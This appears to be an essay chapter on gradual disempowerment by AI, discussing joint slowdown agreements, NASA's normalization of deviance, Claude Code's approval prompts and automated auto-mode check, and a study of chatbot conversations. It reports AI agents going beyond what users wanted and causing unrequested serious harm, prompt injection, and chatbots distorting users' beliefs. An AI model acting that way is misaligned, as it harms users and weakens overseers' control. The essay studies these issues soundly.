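He also sees less reason to act now on gradual disempowerment than on a sudden AI takeover or a coup. By the time those dangers were obvious, it might be too late to respond. People would have years to study a gradual problem as it developed, with better AI to help them.

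Kulveit and colleagues reply that the usual means of correcting course may erode before people use them. Voters might recognise the problem only after strikes had lost their force and governments had stopped depending on their taxes. Events so far support Davidson on whether people will recognise the problem in time, since in 2026 people raised the alarm while they still had votes, wages and jobs inside the AI companies. But the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* also said that the world lacks the tools to slow AI development together. If those tools take years to build, people need to start work on them before the danger is plain.

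Davidson himself describes one obstacle to a deal between two countries about their AI systems. Before relying on the deal, each country might want its own AI to inspect the other's training data and code for hidden flaws. Neither would allow this, for fear that the other country's AI would pass on secrets. Each AI would also have to be inspected before anyone trusted it to inspect the other.

### Stopping together

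If competition drives the slope, the argument that any one company should refuse the first step does badly on the fifth test, whether refusal would change the outcome. A firm that keeps human review while its rivals drop it earns 1 instead of 2, and may make almost no difference to society. The more a critic relies on race dynamics, the more the critic has to address the argument to governments and groups of companies that could stop together.

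Kulveit and colleagues propose two kinds of measure that could support such joint stopping points. The first tracks how much influence people still have. Economists could measure AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. They could also count the major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and measure how much those systems spend without supervision. Others could track how much popular culture people still create. They could also track how complicated laws have become, as a rough guide to whether citizens can understand them.

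The second kind limits AI's influence directly. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI ownership of assets, and tax AI revenue to pay for human participation in important sectors. Kulveit and colleagues expect these limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. Each limit reduces economic value, and the larger the loss, the harder companies will try to get around it.

Measurements only stop people if someone attaches a rule to them, such as "no further delegation in this sector once AI makes half of the major decisions." Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that where to set such thresholds is still an open question. The rule also needs a penalty. In the two-firm game, if a firm is certain to be fined more than 1 for dropping review, keeping it is the better choice whatever the rival does. If inspectors catch only half of the firms that drop review, the fine has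 to be more than 2.

An agreement to slow down also requires a way to detect cheating. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with roughly the access of an employee, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down." The evaluators would have to be careful about what they published, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams usually take more risks when they know how close their rivals are.

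No authority can fine a powerful state in the same way, so agreements between countries depend more on inspection and on each side's fear of restarting the race. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research first, to buy time and show China it is serious, and then to negotiate a joint slowdown. Under his plan, if China kept racing, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei says a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he also wants the United States to seek an agreement with China.

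## Is human oversight already wearing away step by step?

A fine for dropping human review does little good if the reviewers have already stopped paying attention. That can happen without any pressure from rivals, just because nothing has gone wrong so far. In *System Effects*, a chapter comparing two space shuttle accidents, the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this normalization of deviance, in which an organisation gradually comes to treat departures from its own safety standards as normal. She developed the idea by studying the shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in 1986, killing all seven people on board.

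### How NASA got used to damaged seals

Rubber O-rings between the segments of the space shuttle's booster rockets kept hot gas from escaping, but on several flights the gas ate into the rings. According to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, engineers ran tests the first time this happened and thought they understood the problem. The next few launches went well, and then it happened again. A second ring held each time, so NASA waived its requirements for the seals and accepted a small amount of erosion. Before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters advised against flying below 53°F (12°C). Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle took off at 36°F (2°C).

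Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how Vaughan found from the records that NASA had consistently followed a clear decision procedure. The decisions to keep flying had passed the proper reviews. She had expected to find managers who had knowingly broken the rules.

The warnings were easy to misread. A flight with less damage or none would follow a damaged one, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Some bad incidents looked too unusual to happen twice. Once erosion became frequent, engineers took it as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. NASA stopped flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct. But with a schedule to keep and a budget to defend, it did not stop them for a long investigation of a problem the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

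The shuttle's 24 earlier flights without a disaster were weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If every launch had a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe launches in a row would still be 0.96²⁴, or about 38%.

NASA also had several places where someone could have called a halt. Vaughan explains that the formal review before each launch relied on the project engineers' own analysis, and that the internal safety office depended on the organisation it inspected for funding and could not run its own tests. After the accident, a presidential commission called for a safety office with independent funding and direct authority. NASA created the office, but safety staff at each space centre still depended on money from the activities they oversaw. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after years of accepting another recurring fault, falling foam.

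### When is trust in AI earned?

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI. He argued that language models do not reliably follow instructions, yet companies increasingly let the models' output trigger actions with serious consequences. Usually nothing bad happens, so the companies take the absence of a successful attack as proof of security and relax or skip human oversight.

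Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, recommended the essay and shared a related worry about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. He asked whether anyone would care about the problem without a headline-grabbing case of real economic harm.

The temptation Rehberger describes is real, but people also stop checking things for good reasons, which is why nobody reworks a calculator's sums by hand. Trust is better founded when someone has looked for failures, counted them under realistic conditions, and decided beforehand what result would bring the old checks back. NASA had plenty of flights to learn from, but too little data on cold launches for the engineers to win their argument for a delay.

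### The approval button in Claude Code

Many real users have stopped approving their agent's commands, as the imagined software team did. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users by default to approve commands and changes to files. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared users by experience, mostly with data from late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this rose to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users.

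Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, with new users checking each action beforehand and experienced users watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but interruptions are a rough measure of safety. Users most often interrupted to add missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Someone who does this is paying attention, but might still miss a command that deletes a database. The two groups may also differ in other ways, since experienced users may set harder tasks and people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

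The agent's longest turns also got longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, though it later fell somewhat. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns did not suddenly lengthen when new models came out, and Anthropic suggests that growing trust among heavy users was one reason for the increase.

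Where users still had to approve actions, they nearly always did. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a 93% approval rate and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026 the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate proves little by itself, since a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were fine. But many users were also skipping some or all of the prompts. In June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had a rule letting some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

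To see what the approvals were worth, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and an outside research firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an AI model checks the agent's actions in place of the user. The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the automated check caught 89%. The published totals imply this breakdown:

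| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester caught it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, so the human check added almost nothing.

The testers also got worse during a session, catching about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like a small-scale example of Vaughan's process, with each harmless prompt making the next one seem less worth reading. But the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even at the start, so the check was already poor before fatigue weakened it.

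The testers were not working on their own code, and nothing they approved could hurt them. A developer working with a live customer database might read more carefully. In an earlier Anthropic test, the automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

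Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval. The comparison also depends on how often the system flags each kind of session. If it flagged 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and 3 in 1,000 automatic ones, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode, at 7.2 sessions per 100,000 compared with 6.3.

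### Slope or sensible delegation?

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual and team plans. In October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans.

Each of these steps made the next one easier. Frequent prompts encouraged people to click without reading, which became an argument for removing the prompts. Once the automated check was standard in one product, Anthropic could extend it to others. But the figures it published in August covered only Claude Code, and Anthropic had warned in its February report that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test code before releasing it. Anthropic and its business customers also have a commercial reason to want the check to be good enough, since among the businesses that adopted auto mode, its users produced about 25% more code changes.

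But Anthropic deliberately showed people dangerous commands and counted how many they approved, whereas NASA relaxed its standard for the seals because shuttles kept coming back. Users can return to manual approval with a keystroke, and Claude Code goes back to asking them if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

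For routine coding, the change probably made the average user safer. Less public evidence supports its extension to other apps. All the figures come from Anthropic, which makes and sells both the agent and the check, and which commissioned the testing that outsiders did. Vaughan's account of NASA's safety office suggests that someone with separate funding should repeat the tests, especially when a new model changes the kinds of mistakes the agent makes.

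The comparison also sets the automated check against a poor form of human review. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People may review better when they make a few large decisions instead of hundreds of small ones. If so, plan approval could be a workable stopping point even after people no longer approve each command. But users may reject plans for reasons other than danger, so someone would have to slip dangerous plans in among sound ones to test whether reviewers catch them.

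Dropping human review could also make the automated check harder to test. Anthropic's 52 real cases came from sessions where an employee refused an action or someone flagged it afterwards. If fewer people review actions, Anthropic will have fewer such cases to learn from.

### From doing the work to supervising it

Workers in other industries are also moving into supervision. In *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) studied more than 20 companies in healthcare, finance, retail and manufacturing. One insurer wanted its field staff to review what an AI system found in manuals instead of searching the manuals themselves. Most of the changes were incremental. Companies generally kept a person overseeing the AI, and the researchers saw no significant layoffs linked to the AI.

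They add that this does not show what will happen over the next three years. Most of the companies were established firms that change slowly, and they began discussing AI agents only near the end of the study.

Pilots and power-station operators have long supervised machines, and some of these jobs are interesting and well paid. But a supervisor has to know enough to spot a mistake. At the drug company BMS, an experienced employee could check an AI-written draft of an application for drug approval, but a novice could not tell whether to trust it. If AI takes over the work novices learn from, companies may later run short of people who can supervise it. Armstrong and Shah therefore want more training for experts in fields such as medicine and computer science, even if demand for beginners falls for a while.

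One technology company in the study deliberately stopped partway. It let a language model sort customers' questions but used simpler software to send fixed replies, because it could not predict exactly what the model would write. This shows that a company can take the first step and refuse the next when it has a clear reason.

Armstrong and Shah also worry that workers will pass on convincing AI output without understanding it, because colleagues seldom trace errors back to them. They suggest random checks, like the extra screenings at airports. A company could go further and plant known errors in the AI's work, as Anthropic did with its testers, which would soon show whether its supervisors were reading what they approved.

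### When the user is the only check

Someone who asks a chatbot for personal advice usually has no supervisor and relies on their own judgement. *Who's in Charge?* examined how chatbots might weaken that judgement. Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic led the study, and two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. *Who's in Charge?* uses the term "situational disempowerment" for cases where a person's beliefs become inaccurate, or their value judgements or actions stop reflecting their own values.

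The researchers had AI models assess 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. The models gave each conversation three ratings, from "none" to "severe", for whether the chatbot might distort the user's beliefs, whether the user was handing over moral judgements, and whether the user was handing over personal decisions or actions. Asking whether to send a message now might count as mild, while leaving many decisions in different parts of life to the chatbot would be severe. The ratings measure *potential* disempowerment, because a conversation seldom shows what someone values or does afterwards.

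Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two severe forms were rarer. The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. In a few cases the harm seemed to have happened already. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that the chatbot had written, then came back to say the words had not felt like their own.

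To look for a trend, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot explain all of the increase. But people who leave ratings are not typical users, and the mix of people who leave them may have changed. For instance, as models make fewer simple mistakes, users may complain about them less often, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample.

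Users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs up more often than average. If a company trained its models to earn more of these ratings, the models could gradually give more disempowering responses. But when the researchers tested a model used to score answers in Anthropic-style training, choosing the answers it scored highest neither increased nor reduced disempowering responses by much.

The ratings differed once harm seemed to have occurred. People who had acted against their own values, and often regretted it, gave fewer thumbs up than average, while people who had taken on false beliefs gave more. User approval is therefore a poor safeguard against harm that users cannot see.

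### From one person to a whole society

A society could lose control even if every individual thought clearly. *Who's in Charge?* notes that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. Careful, well-informed workers would still lose bargaining power if employers stopped needing them. A country with many careless reviewers might have many accidents and still be able to vote for stricter rules.

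Kulveit and colleagues describe a chain in which companies first hand work to AI, and then people's share of income falls. The companies in the MIT study had begun the first step without large job losses. Claude Code's users have handed over many small decisions, but they still choose what to build and can stop using the agent. Losing a skill doesn't necessarily mean losing control, since someone who relies on satellite navigation and cannot steer by the stars still decides where to go.

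It is more worrying when people keep the right to take a decision back from an AI system but are no longer able to make it themselves. A company could test for this by having staff do some work without AI each year and checking whether the results get worse. A government could suspend an AI system in one tax office for a week and see whether its officials could still assess a tax return.
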